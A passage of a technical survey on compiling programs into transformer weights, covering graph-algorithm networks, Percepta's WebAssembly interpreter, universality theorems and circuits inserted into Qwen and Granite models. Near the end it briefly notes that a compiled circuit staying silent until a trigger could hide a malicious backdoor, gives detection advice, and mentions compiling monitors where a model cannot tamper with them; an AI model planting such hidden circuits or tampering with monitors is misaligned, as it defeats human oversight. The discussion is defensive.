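Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths repeatedly selects the closest unvisited node and checks whether going through it shortens the path to any of its neighbours. The network can check all the neighbours in one pass, but it searches for the closest node one candidate per pass. During this search, a flag prevents the other steps from changing anything. Visiting every node of a 64-node graph therefore takes about $64 \times 64 \approx 4{,}100$ passes.

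Dijkstra's algorithm and breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, each take 17 layers. Depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it can before turning back, takes 15. A single 19-layer network can run any of these three algorithms, depending on its input. Finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another takes 22 layers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also describe an 11-layer SUBLEQ machine that can read the graph but not change it.

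The width of these networks doesn't depend on the size of the graph, because each node's address is a point on a circle, which always takes two numbers. The network moves to the next node by rotating the point through a small angle. This requires greater precision, because neighbouring addresses are close together. At the angle used in the tests, 0.01 radians, a circle has room for 628 nodes, and the dot product of neighbouring addresses is 0.99995, compared with 1 for a match. With Loom's binary addresses, the gap is at least 2.

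Rotations also introduce small errors, which the network removes by looking up the correct address. One layer compares the inexact address with every node's address and rounds the results so that only the matching node has a 1. The next layer copies the exact address from that node. The network also rounds yes-or-no values, but it can't round path lengths because they have no fixed set of valid values.

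Comparing two lengths is also approximate. To test whether $c$ is less than $d$, the network computes

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 1 if $d$ exceeds $c$ by at least $\varepsilon$ and 0 if it doesn't exceed it at all. Any difference in between gives a fraction. A second constant limits how large the values may become. If a graph exceeds these limits, the network can return a wrong answer or never stop.

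In tests on CLRS, a benchmark of standard algorithms, the compiled networks solved every example for all four algorithms. For each algorithm, the examples included 32 test graphs with 64 nodes each, well below the limit of 628 nodes.

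## Running a program as a growing sequence of tokens

A language model that generates text can only append tokens to its sequence, whereas a looped transformer overwrites a fixed-size memory on every pass. To run a program, the language model has to append a record of each change of state. To read a register or memory cell, it has to find the most recent record of a change to that location.

Tzamos and others at the company Percepta built an interpreter that works this way, described in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026). It executes WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C compilers can target. The weights contain the interpreter, and the program is a sequence of tokens at the start of the text.

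### A trace of 3 + 5

WebAssembly instructions take their operands from the top of a stack and put the result back there. To add 3 and 5, a program pushes both numbers and then adds them. The model generates these tokens:

| Instruction | Tokens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 03 00 00 00, commit +1 | 3 |
| Push 5 | 05 00 00 00, commit +1 | 3, 5 |
| Add | 08 00 00 00, commit −1 | 8 |

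Two more records output the 8 and halt the program. Each number has four bytes, lowest byte first. The commit token ends the record, and the number shown matches the change in the stack's depth. Four bytes and a commit make five tokens, the most that any instruction takes, according to Tzamos.

To generate the record for the addition, the network must determine which instruction comes next, how deep the stack is and which two numbers are on top. The depth is the sum of all the changes so far. A head whose keys are all equal spreads its attention evenly and outputs the average change, and multiplying this by the number of tokens gives the sum. After the two pushes, the trace contains two changes of +1 in ten tokens, so the average is 0.2 and the depth is 2. The feed-forward sub-layer can do the multiplication because each of its hidden units multiplies two numbers, one of which has passed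 through a ReLU. Similarly, the instruction pointer is the sum of all the steps and jumps so far.

The trace does not include the stack addresses of the two numbers. They are unnecessary because attention reads the vectors that the layers computed at earlier positions as well as the tokens themselves. When the model records a push, it can compute the address from the depth and use it as the key for that position.

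### Looking up an address with two numbers

A key in Loom has one dimension for each bit of the address. Tzamos uses only two dimensions for any address. A write to address $j$ has the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a read from address $i$ has the query $(i, 1)$, which gives the score

$$(i, 1)\cdot(2j, -j^2) = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2.$$

The score is highest when $j = i$ and at least 1 lower for every other address. (The post prints the key as $(2j, j^2)$. With that sign, the head would always select the largest address.)

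Suppose that a program has made five writes and now reads address 3:

| Write | Address | Value | Key | Score | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | (6, −9) | 9 | 9.01 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | (10, −25) | 5 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | (4, −4) | 8 | 8.03 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | (6, −9) | 9 | 9.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | (2, −1) | 5 | 5.05 |

The correct answer is 6, from the fourth write, but the first write has the same key and therefore the same score. Tzamos specifies that the head averages tied values, which would give 7.5, a number the program never stored. The post doesn't explain how the head selects the latest write. A small bonus for later writes would be enough, as in the last column, where the bonus grows by 0.01 with each write. The bonus must stay below 1, or a recent write to a neighbouring address could outscore the correct one.

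Reading an address that the program has never written to causes a different problem. A read from address 4 would return a value from address 3 or 5, when it should return 0 because WebAssembly memory is initialized to 0. The interpreter therefore needs either an initial write to every address or a test for an exact match. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) requires each address in such a machine to hold the last value written to it, or 0 if there is none.

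### From a scan to a search

Normally, a language model compares each new query with the keys of all earlier tokens. Step $t$ requires $t$ comparisons per head, so generating a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons per head.

Each two-dimensional key is a point in the plane, and the query is a direction. Their dot product, or score, measures how far the point lies in that direction, and the head needs the farthest point. This point is always a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points. Any point inside the polygon is a weighted average of the corners, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them.

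The queries here always point upwards, since their second number is 1, so the highest-scoring corner is on the upper edge of the polygon. The scores along this edge rise from left to right up to that corner and then fall. The model can compare two neighbouring corners in the middle and discard everything on the side of the lower-scoring one. Each comparison halves the candidates, so a search among $t$ points takes about $\log_2 t$ comparisons, or about 20 for a million points.

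In the example, the upper edge runs through addresses 1, 2, 3 and 5. The scores for 2 and 3 are 8.03 and 9.04, so the search continues to the right. The score for 5 is 5.02, so the search selects address 3 after two comparisons. The first write to address 3 lies directly below the fourth and is no longer on the upper edge, so the search excludes overwritten values.

Each new token also adds a point, and the model has to update the polygon. A balanced search tree can do this in $O(\log t)$ time on average, because a corner never returns once a new point removes it. The time per step therefore falls from $O(t)$ to $O(\log t)$.

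The search finds only the best key, whereas softmax gives some attention to all of them. Tzamos suggests approximating softmax by retrieving the best $k$ keys from nested hulls and ignoring the rest, which would take $O(k + \log t)$ time. The method also extends to three dimensions, but becomes less efficient as the number of dimensions grows.

A network with two-dimensional heads can still be large, because it can have any number of them. Turkcan describes Percepta's model as having seven layers, a width of 36 and 18 heads, and the PyTorch code in the post has the same dimensions. The seven layers in that code contain 63,504 weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The posted code uses PyTorch's standard attention, which applies softmax to every earlier token, so the speedup depends on separate code that replaces standard attention during generation.

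Packing an address into two numbers requires high precision. The matching address always scores 1 higher than the next best, but the scores grow with the square of the address. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every integer exactly only up to about 16.8 million, or $4{,}096^2$, so rounding can hide the difference beyond address 4,096. With 64-bit numbers, this limit rises to about address 95 million. Using a small bonus to distinguish new writes from old ones requires still more precision.

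### Percepta's claims about speed

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU. At five tokens per instruction, that is at least 6,000 instructions per second, compared with about 100 for Loom on a GPU. But the two machines have different instruction sets, and only Loom's computation per instruction stays constant as the program runs.

In one demonstration, the model ran a compiled Sudoku solver and solved a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, the trace could contain at most about 5.4 million tokens. Tzamos also reports 100% accuracy on Sudoku benchmarks and contrasts this with neural networks that learn to solve the puzzles. But the compiled solver supplies the whole method, so the result tests whether the interpreter executes a program correctly, not whether a transformer can discover one. According to daily.dev, another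 demonstration ran the Hungarian algorithm, which matches two groups, such as workers and jobs, at the lowest total cost.

All of these figures come from the company. Tzamos also claims that the transformer executes any correct program correctly, but the post contains no proof.

### Constructed or trained weights

The post is ambiguous about where the weights came from. Tzamos writes that the model "learns" the interpreter, but in the next sentence he refers to compilation machinery for generating the weights.

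Percepta's later releases suggest that the weights are constructed rather than trained. On GitHub, Percepta describes its transformer-vm repository as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights. PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights* summarises Percepta's second post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, in the same terms. *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, an outside developer's partial translation of the code, lists the original's parts, which include a language for describing a computation as a graph, a scheduler, a module that constructs the weights analytically and the convex-hull search. The list contains no training step.

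The released interpreter is therefore a compiled model in the sense used for Tracr and ALTA. In the March demonstrations, the weights contained only the interpreter. Tzamos presented compiling individual programs into the weights as a further step.

### A rebuild from the post alone

Critics objected that the March post included no code or weights, so readers could not check it. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an attempt to rebuild the machine from the post's description. An AI agent, directed by a software architect who doesn't specialise in machine learning, wrote about 6,000 lines of Python in a day and a half.

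The resulting machine has 964 compiled parameters, uses five of its 18 attention heads, and supports 12 instructions, compared with about 200 in WebAssembly. On every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, it generated exactly the same tokens as an ordinary interpreter. This supports the claim that two-dimensional lookups and running sums are enough for a small stack machine, but it doesn't confirm Percepta's reported speed or Sudoku results. The agent that built the machine also wrote the tests.

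With 50,000 entries, the rebuild's search was 35 times faster than a scan. The search makes only a few dozen comparisons instead of 50,000, but the speedup is much smaller than that reduction because a processor can make a scan's comparisons in parallel, while each step of a search has to wait for the previous one.

austegard.com calls the emphasis on the convex hull slightly misleading, because the speedup comes from scores that rise to a single peak. For memory lookups, this is a fair point. All the keys lie on a parabola, so every address is a corner and the hull rules out none of them. The search then amounts to finding a number in a sorted list. The hull matters for heads whose keys are scattered across the plane, where it can exclude most of the points.

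The rebuild also simplified the running sums. A head can copy the total from the previous token, and the feed-forward sub-layer can add the latest change, instead of a head averaging over the whole trace. In an attempt to train the interpreter rather than compile it, the model learned to fetch both operands but not to add them reliably.

People disagree about whether any of this is better than calling an ordinary interpreter. Tzamos argues that an external tool returns only an answer, while the trace shows every step, although an ordinary interpreter can print its steps too. austegard.com suggests that the answer depends on whether gradients need to pass through the execution so that a larger model could learn to use it. The search makes this difficult because a small change in a query usually leaves the same key in first place, so the output stays the same and gradient descent gets no information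 about how to improve the query. Choosing a single token at each step causes the same problem. Training through the interpreter would require softer versions of both the search and the token choice.

### What the universality theorems assume

Pérez and colleagues proved that a transformer generating tokens can simulate any Turing machine. *Big Bird* (2020) later extended the result to models where each token attends to only some of the others. According to that paper, the transformer of Pérez and colleagues treats the tokens as a history of the tape and attends over the full history to retrieve the symbol that the machine reads next. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* provides code for a related construction, which uses binary adders and attention that selects a single position.

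The proof by Pérez and colleagues assumes unlimited precision and unlimited text. *Big Bird* argues that unlimited precision is necessary because a transformer would otherwise have only finitely many states. But the text can also serve as memory. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) fix both the number of parameters and their precision, and let only the context length grow.

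Their one-layer, one-head transformer simulates a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front, looks up what to do for that symbol and the machine's current state, and may add symbols at the back. The feed-forward sub-layer contains the lookup table, and each generated token goes to the back of the queue. All tokens have the same key, so the head has to find the front of the queue by position rather than content. The context must be long enough to hold the queue.

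Turkcan notes that Schuurmans and colleagues (2024) use a similar machine, called a Lag system. Its rules read a fixed number of symbols at the front of a string, remove the first symbol and append new ones at the back. A model that applies the rules therefore needs only a short window of the string at a time, although the string may grow without limit.

Queues simplify these proofs but make the resulting machines slow, because a machine has to move everything in front of a symbol to the back of the queue before it can read that symbol. With 1,000 symbols of memory, a single read can take nearly 1,000 tokens. Tzamos makes this objection to universality results in general and presents Percepta's five tokens per instruction as the answer.

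More recent theorems also cover efficiency. Their transformers simulate a word RAM, a model of an ordinary computer that can directly access any memory cell, each of which holds $w$ bits. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, the transformer appends a record of each write, as Percepta's does, but encodes addresses and values one bit at a time. Every step except the last takes at most $3w + 5$ tokens, or 101 for 32-bit words. The last step also prints the output, so its length grows with the number of output values. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but for 32-bit words the parameters are integers no larger than 33, so the construction avoids the huge scores of two-dimensional keys.

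*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) puts the program in the weights instead. The network has one group of attention heads for each line of the program, and all the groups fetch their operands at every step. A step that changes $K$ memory cells is recorded as a separator followed by $2Kw + 3K + 1$ tokens, where $w$ is the word size in bits. With 32-bit words, an instruction that changes one value and the program counter takes 135 tokens after the separator. A longer program makes the network wider but doesn't lengthen the record of a step.

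### Softmax and long traces

The search for a single best key and the queue's fixed position both avoid a problem with softmax. A multiplier large enough for a short trace may be too small for a long one. Suppose a program has written once to address 3 and 100,000 times to address 2, and now reads address 3. With $\lambda = 10$, each write to address 2 gets only 0.0045% as much attention as the write to address 3, but together they get 4.5 times as much, so the correct value receives only 18% of the total. A larger multiplier only postpones the problem if the trace can grow without limit.

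Whether transformers with softmax are Turing complete was therefore a separate question. According to Turkcan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) settled it. Real language models also encode positions differently from many theoretical ones. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) analyses a model that generates one token at a time and rotates its queries and keys according to their positions, as pretrained models commonly do.

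All of these machines must fit their memory into the context window, which is limited in real models. *Position* (2026) argues that Turing completeness depends heavily on how the context is managed. For example, a queue machine keeps copying its data to the end of the text, so it can discard anything older than the current queue. An interpreter like Percepta's, which keeps a log of writes, can't simply discard its oldest tokens, because one of them may hold the only record of a variable that the program still needs. A program with 100 variables that runs for a million instructions may therefore need a context of up to five million tokens, even though its current state would fit in a few hundred.

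## Inserting compiled circuits into pretrained language models

Percepta's interpreter runs in a small transformer that does nothing else and can't hold a conversation. Several projects from late 2026 instead insert a compiled circuit into a host model, a pretrained language model that keeps its own weights and gains new ones. The host reads the question and writes the reply, while the circuit does the computation that has to be exact.

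### What a pretrained host changes

Tracr and ALTA leave out normalisation, but most current language models use RMS normalisation, which rescales the vector before each sub-layer. If $x$ has $D$ numbers, the sub-layer receives $\lambda x$, apart from a fixed weight for each dimension, with

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_j x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

A value of 1 becomes 2 if the vector's root mean square is 0.5, and 0.05 if the root mean square is 20. Tanmay Sah reports in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that $\lambda$ varies by a factor of more than 250.

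The hosts' feed-forward sub-layers also have no biases. A circuit can keep a constant 1 in a spare dimension and use its weights as biases, but normalisation rescales that constant too. And instead of applying ReLU, the sub-layers multiply two projections of the input entry by entry:

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

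SiLU is a smooth function that stays within 0.28 of ReLU, so a compiler can approximate ReLU by scaling SiLU's input up and its output down. But a gated layer multiplies SiLU's output by a second linear function of $x$, so when normalisation halves $x$, the product falls to roughly a quarter.

Many hosts also rotate the queries and keys in attention (rotary encoding), so attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. Qwen3.5, the host in most of these projects, uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers. The rest are Gated DeltaNet layers, which summarise earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size.

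Finally, host models usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It represents every integer from −256 to 256, but only even ones between 256 and 512. Even Loom's 8-bit subtraction would produce errors in this format, because its intermediate values can reach 384.

### Exact thresholds in bfloat16

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, build their circuit from threshold units. Each one uses the same pair of ReLUs as Giannou and colleagues' addition to test whether an integer $z$ is at least a threshold $\theta$:

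$$[z \ge \theta] = \mathrm{relu}(z-\theta+1) - \mathrm{relu}(z-\theta).$$

If $z \ge \theta$, both terms are active and differ by 1. If $z \le \theta - 1$, neither exceeds 0. These are the only cases because $z$ and $\theta$ are integers.

The formula is exact only if the network can represent both terms. Suppose that $z$ lies between −100 and 300 and that $\theta = 20$. For $z = 300$, the terms are 281 and 280. bfloat16 has no 281 and rounds it to 280, so the unit outputs 0 where it should output 1. The mirrored form tests for the opposite condition:

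$$[z < \theta] = \mathrm{relu}(\theta-z) - \mathrm{relu}(\theta-z-1).$$

For $z = 300$, both terms are now 0, which is correct because 300 is not below 20. The largest number this form produces is $20 - (-100) = 120$, well within the limit. Subtracting the form's result from 1 gives the original test.

In general, let $z$ range from $\ell$ to $u$. The first form needs numbers up to $u-\theta+1$, and the mirrored form needs numbers up to $\theta-\ell$. These limits add to $u-\ell+1$. If the span $u-\ell$ is at most 511, they can't both exceed 256, so at least one form is exact for any threshold. Wider sums need extra circuitry that splits them into parts and passes on carries.

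### A processor in front of Qwen

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) describes a 32-bit RISC-V processor compiled into 11 layers placed before the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B. RISC-V is an open instruction set, and ordinary C compilers can produce programs for it. The processor supports RISC-V's basic integer, multiplication and division instructions, and has an additional unit for very large numbers.

Its memory is the state of the Gated DeltaNet layers. Each head of such a layer stores a matrix $S$. For every token, the head computes a key $k$ and a value $v$ and updates the matrix:

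$$S \leftarrow gS + \beta\,k\,(v - g\,S^\top k)^\top.$$

The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old contents is kept, and the write strength $\beta$ determines how far the update moves the stored value towards $v$. In ordinary use, together they produce a fading blend of earlier tokens. Agrawal sets both to 1 and uses one-hot keys. The product $S^\top k$ is then the row that $k$ selects, and the update replaces only that row with $v$.

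For example, suppose three rows contain the numbers 5, 9 and 2. To write 7 to the second row, the head uses the key (0, 1, 0), finds 9 there and adds $7 - 9 = -2$. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, the row would end up at 8 instead. With $g = 0.9$, the other two rows would fade to 4.5 and 1.8. A one-hot query reads a row back in the same way.

In this memory, a new value replaces the old one, and the memory stays the same size however long the program runs, unlike Percepta's growing log. Agrawal credits Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) with showing that this update rule can act as an associative memory. Qwenputer builds on that by making the memory exact and addressable inside a production model.

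The processor still runs by generating tokens, three for each instruction. The first specifies the memory row to write to, the second gives the value, and the third ends the instruction. According to Agrawal, the processor passes the official RISC-V tests, its programs give the same results as the emulator QEMU, and it ran 18 million instructions on its own outputs without an error. That would be about 54 million tokens. Only the developer has reported these results.

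Qwenputer is more than twice as large as its host model. Its model page, divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, lists 9 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* reports that it takes up almost 19 GB and that the processor can run the game Doom, though very slowly. The article also describes a file system that holds up to 512 files in the same recurrent state. The files persist if the user saves that state after a conversation.

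Similar projects followed, using the same family of host models. In *nesformer*, dbreunig compiled the NES game console's processor into a Qwen3.5 model. Chawla and Dhiman also cite qwenGPU, a processor that works on several values in parallel, and qwenFS, another developer's file system.

### Qwenputer's arithmetic scores

Qwen needed no training to use the processor. It writes a request in the format it already knows for calling external tools, and the compiled layers write the response. Agrawal compared this with the unmodified model and with the same model calling Python, on arithmetic problems from DeepMind:

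| Problem set | Qwen alone | Qwen with Python | Qwenputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Long chains of multiplication and division | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |

Each set has only 40 questions, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a Korean forum post. One question is worth 2.5 points, and Qwenputer and Python differ by one question in every row. The scores show only that the processor is about as useful as Python for these problems. PyTorchKR also notes that a perfect score on a second benchmark in Agrawal's chart came from an earlier version with a different processor.

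### Cancelling the normalisation

Qwenputer adds whole layers, whereas Sah spreads a calculator through the host model's existing layers. The calculator's circuits add, subtract and multiply signed numbers of up to six digits in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and in Qwen3.5-4B.

The method against normalisation starts from a reference dimension that contains a constant 1. Normalisation multiplies the reference and a stored value $x$ by the same unknown $\lambda$, so their ratio is still $x$. The difficulty is to divide with a gated sub-layer. A hidden unit whose two projections are $-\alpha r$ and $-\alpha v$, where $r = \lambda$ and $v = \lambda x$, outputs

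$$\mathrm{SiLU}(-\alpha r)\,(-\alpha v) = \frac{\alpha^2\,r\,v}{1+e^{\alpha r}}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, this output rises to a peak and falls again. Changing $\lambda$ moves the peak to a different $\alpha$. Sah therefore uses a row of units whose values of $\alpha$ grow by a constant factor, so that some of them are always near the peak. Integrating over all scales and substituting $t = \alpha r$ gives

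$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\alpha^2 r v}{1+e^{\alpha r}}\,\frac{d\alpha}{\alpha} = \frac{v}{r}\int_0^\infty \frac{t}{e^t+1}\,dt = \frac{\pi^2}{12}\cdot\frac{v}{r}.$$

A finite sum comes very close to this integral. With $\alpha_k = e^{0.55k}$,

$$\frac{12 \times 0.55}{\pi^2}\sum_k \mathrm{SiLU}(-\alpha_k r)(-\alpha_k v) \approx \frac{v}{r} = x,$$

and the spacing causes a relative error below 0.001%. The units have to cover the whole range of $\lambda$, but nobody needs to know its value for a particular token.

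A threshold takes two layers. The first computes a number $p$ that is large if $x$ is above the threshold and almost 0 if it is below. The second divides $p$ by itself, which gives 1 if $p$ is large. If $p$ is almost 0, it falls outside the range the units cover, so the result is close to 0. Sah proves that a single gated layer without biases can't produce a threshold at every scale, because its output shrinks with $\lambda^2$.

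### Moving digits between tokens

In Granite, the circuit's attention heads have to select a token at a fixed distance. Rotary encoding makes this hard because the rotations change slowly, so nearby distances look alike. With the usual positive weights on the rotation frequencies, a wrong distance can't score less than 0.61 when the right one scores 1. Sah gives some frequencies negative weights, which lowers the score of every wrong distance within 1,024 tokens to −0.355 or less.

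Tokens that aren't part of a calculation have keys of 0, so they score 0. When a head's target is missing, these tokens outscore the wrong ones, and their values are also 0. They work like Tracr's marker token. Because the source and target tokens have different values of $\lambda$, the head copies the reference along with the digit, and the next feed-forward sub-layer divides one by the other.

In Qwen, the circuit leaves all eight attention layers alone. It uses Gated DeltaNet in the opposite way from Qwenputer, setting the gate to practically 0 so that the layer forgets everything. That leaves only a short convolution, which gives each token access to the three before it, and several such layers in a row reach nine tokens back. The convolution's output passes through SiLU, which would distort the digits, so the circuit sends both $u$ and $-u$ through SiLU and recovers $u$ using the identity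 $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-u) = u$.

The circuit also needs its own dimensions in the residual stream, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, on top of the original 2,560. Normalisation then averages over more dimensions, which would enlarge the host's values. Multiplying the host's normalisation weights by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$ corrects this, where $d$ is the original number of dimensions and $K$ is the number added. The factor is 0.83 for Granite. Without the correction, Qwen's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 92.7% to 38.5%.

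### Accuracy and damage to the host

Sah tested both models on 1,200 arithmetic problems:

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the circuit | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Correct with the circuit | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Digits from the circuit correct | 99.2% | 100% |

Granite sometimes continues a correct answer with a decimal point and more digits after the circuit has finished. If those answers count as wrong, its score drops to 90.8%. The circuit's own errors in Granite come from bfloat16 and disappear with 32-bit numbers. Precision matters even more for an experimental division circuit, which solved all 10,000 problems with 32-bit numbers but only 56.1% of them in bfloat16.

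For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both host models on 12,800 examples, after which Granite scored 42.2% and Qwen 61.7%. The unmodified Qwen scored 73.7%. Fine-tuning made Qwen worse, so the result is weak evidence of what careful training could achieve.

On 4,392 questions about other subjects, both models did about as well as before, though this required a correction to Granite's circuit. Granite reads and writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits, but an early version of the circuit wrote single digits. On 60 word problems, the model's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. The circuit calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, but Granite then misread the numbers, for example as decimals. Once the circuit wrote the usual chunks, accuracy rose to 70%.

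The nonzero weights of each circuit make up less than 0.06% of the model. But storing them in ordinary matrices padded with zeros roughly doubles or triples the model's parameter count. Sah avoids most of this increase by running the circuit's weights separately. Qwen then uses 10.65 GiB of memory, compared with 7.94 GiB for the original. Users therefore have to choose between an ordinary checkpoint and a smaller one that requires special software.

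### Running a small language model inside a large one

A compiled processor can run any program that fits in its memory, including another neural network. QwenPU, Agrawal's extension of Qwenputer, adds a vector unit and runs stories260K, a 260,000-parameter language model that writes children's stories. QwenPU needs about 53,000 host tokens for each story token, or about 25,000 per character.

Chawla and Dhiman compile the story generator without a processor in between. Their compiler's specification is a network trained by gradient descent, which they designed to fit the host's arithmetic. The network predicts the next of 64 characters from the last 16 characters and eight memory reads, using three layers of threshold units. Each unit in the first layer adds 24 numbers between −7 and 7, so its sum spans at most $24 \times 14 = 336$. Units in the other two layers have at most 500 nonzero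 weights, each −1 or 1, and inputs of 0 or 1, so their sums span at most 500. These spans are all below 511, so one feed-forward sub-layer can compute a whole layer exactly.

The memory reads compensate for the short window. Each one looks up which character followed the same few characters the last time they occurred in the story. Gated DeltaNet state holds the tables, with the same settings as Qwenputer's memory.

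One pass through the host then produces one character:

| | QwenPU | LM² | LM², larger host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkpoint | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB | about 56 GB |
| Bits per character | 0.894 | 1.145 | 1.132 |

Bits per character measure how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A score of 0.894 means the model gives the correct character a geometric average probability of about 54%, and 1.145 means about 45%. The first figure comes from the original version of stories260K, while QwenPU runs a version with weights rounded to four bits, so the real gap may be smaller. The difference is still noticeable, and according to Chawla and Dhiman, LM² loses track of the characters in its stories within a few sentences.

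The ratio of 25,000 to 1 is not a speedup, because each pass through LM² does far more of the inner model's work and the two systems have different hosts and inner models. On one NVIDIA L4 graphics card, LM² writes 85 to 90 characters per second if it skips Qwen's own layers while writing a story. An earlier build that ran every layer wrote about seven characters per second.

### Saving space in the residual stream

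The original QwenPU compiler stores the output of each neuron of the inner model in its own dimension of the residual stream until the next layer reads it. The story generator has 6,400 neurons, so this takes up a lot of space. Chawla and Dhiman store the next layer's sums instead.

If a neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1 to three neurons in the next layer, the compiler writes these weights directly into the neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$. When the neuron is active, the sub-layer adds 1, −1 and 1 to three running sums, and the neuron's own output never enters the residual stream. This helps because the layers get narrower, with 2,048 neurons in the second layer feeding only 256 in the third. The compiler splits any sum with more than 256 positive or 256 negative weights so that partial results stay exact.

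This, together with building the keys for memory lookups only just before they are needed, reduced the width of the merged model from 6,912 to 5,632 and the checkpoint from 22 to 18.1 GB. The checkpoint is still very large for a host with 0.8 billion parameters, which would take about 1.6 GB by itself. Qwen's own matrices also have to grow from their original width of 1,024 to the new width, and they are mostly filled with zeros. The same effect explains the 56 GB for the larger host, which is twice the size of QwenPU.

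### Attaching circuits with training

Other methods use gradient descent to connect a compiled circuit to a language model. Weng and colleagues (2024) call their modules compiled neural networks (CoNNs), and each one contains a fixed rule. According to Sah, trained adapters fuse these modules with the language model. The rule stays exact, but how well the adapters are trained limits how reliable the connection can be.

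Tracr-Injection (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) starts from a RASP program and reserves part of the host's existing residual stream for the program's variables. It then uses distillation to train the host to reproduce the program's behaviour. Unlike in the other methods, the final weights are learned, so nothing guarantees that they carry out the program on every input.

Sah tested reserving the dimensions without the training. Granite still solved 97.5% of the arithmetic problems, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. Granite uses all of its dimensions, so removing some destroys its language ability unless training repairs the damage. Adding new dimensions instead left the perplexity at 14.3.

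*Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) proposes adding memory, registers, basic operations and a library of compiled algorithms to a transformer based on LLaMA 3. Gradients can pass through all of these additions, so the model could learn which algorithm to call and with which inputs. By contrast, the exact circuits described above block gradients much as Percepta's search does, because a threshold unit is flat everywhere except between $\theta - 1$ and $\theta$.

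### Compared with an external program

Inserting a circuit has no accuracy advantage over calling Python. In Sah's tests, a simple program that detected arithmetic and passed it to Python scored 100% with no additional weights. Python also handles division, decimals and numbers of any length.

The argument for insertion is mainly about deployment. Sah points to isolated or regulated systems, where running arbitrary code is a security risk and a single file of weights is easier to approve. Yet Qwenputer needs the program RvChat to load the processor's software into the recurrent state and hide the execution tokens from Qwen's layers, and LM² needs an outside program for routing and decoding. These programs don't do the calculations, but neither model works without them. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model can run on the same computer, may need fewer resources and is easier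 to update. They don't claim an advantage over it.

A circuit inside the weights could in principle use the host model's intermediate results, but the circuits in these three systems only read and produce tokens, as an external tool would. If the host writes down the wrong multiplication for a word problem, the circuit computes it exactly, but the result doesn't answer the problem. In Sah's tests on 1,319 word problems, the calculator raised Granite's accuracy only from 73.2% to 74.2%.

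### Who decides when the circuit runs

In Qwenputer, the host calls the processor by writing a tool call, so a model that is wrongly confident in its own arithmetic can leave the processor unused. In LM², the routing program prompts the host to judge whether a message requests a story, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". With the smaller host, this method routed 56 of 60 messages correctly. The four mistakes included sending a request for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower to the story generator.

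Sah's calculator circuit itself detects sums of a certain form and overrides the host's next tokens until the answer is complete. It never activated by mistake in 11,134 tests on other text. The tradeoff is a narrow definition of a sum, which excludes chains of operations, decimals and parentheses. It also excludes "888+-25=", because the tokenizer merges the two signs. The host answers these itself, and the user can't tell from an answer whether the host or the circuit produced it.

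Because the circuit adds exactly zero until its trigger appears, ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would not reveal a malicious one. Sah recommends comparing a downloaded model's dimensions with the official ones, searching its weights for blocks with no connection to the rest, and verifying checksums. Agrawal suggests using the circuit's separation from the rest of the model to protect monitoring tools, which would be compiled into the weights where the model could not tamper with them.

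## Language models that write the weights themselves

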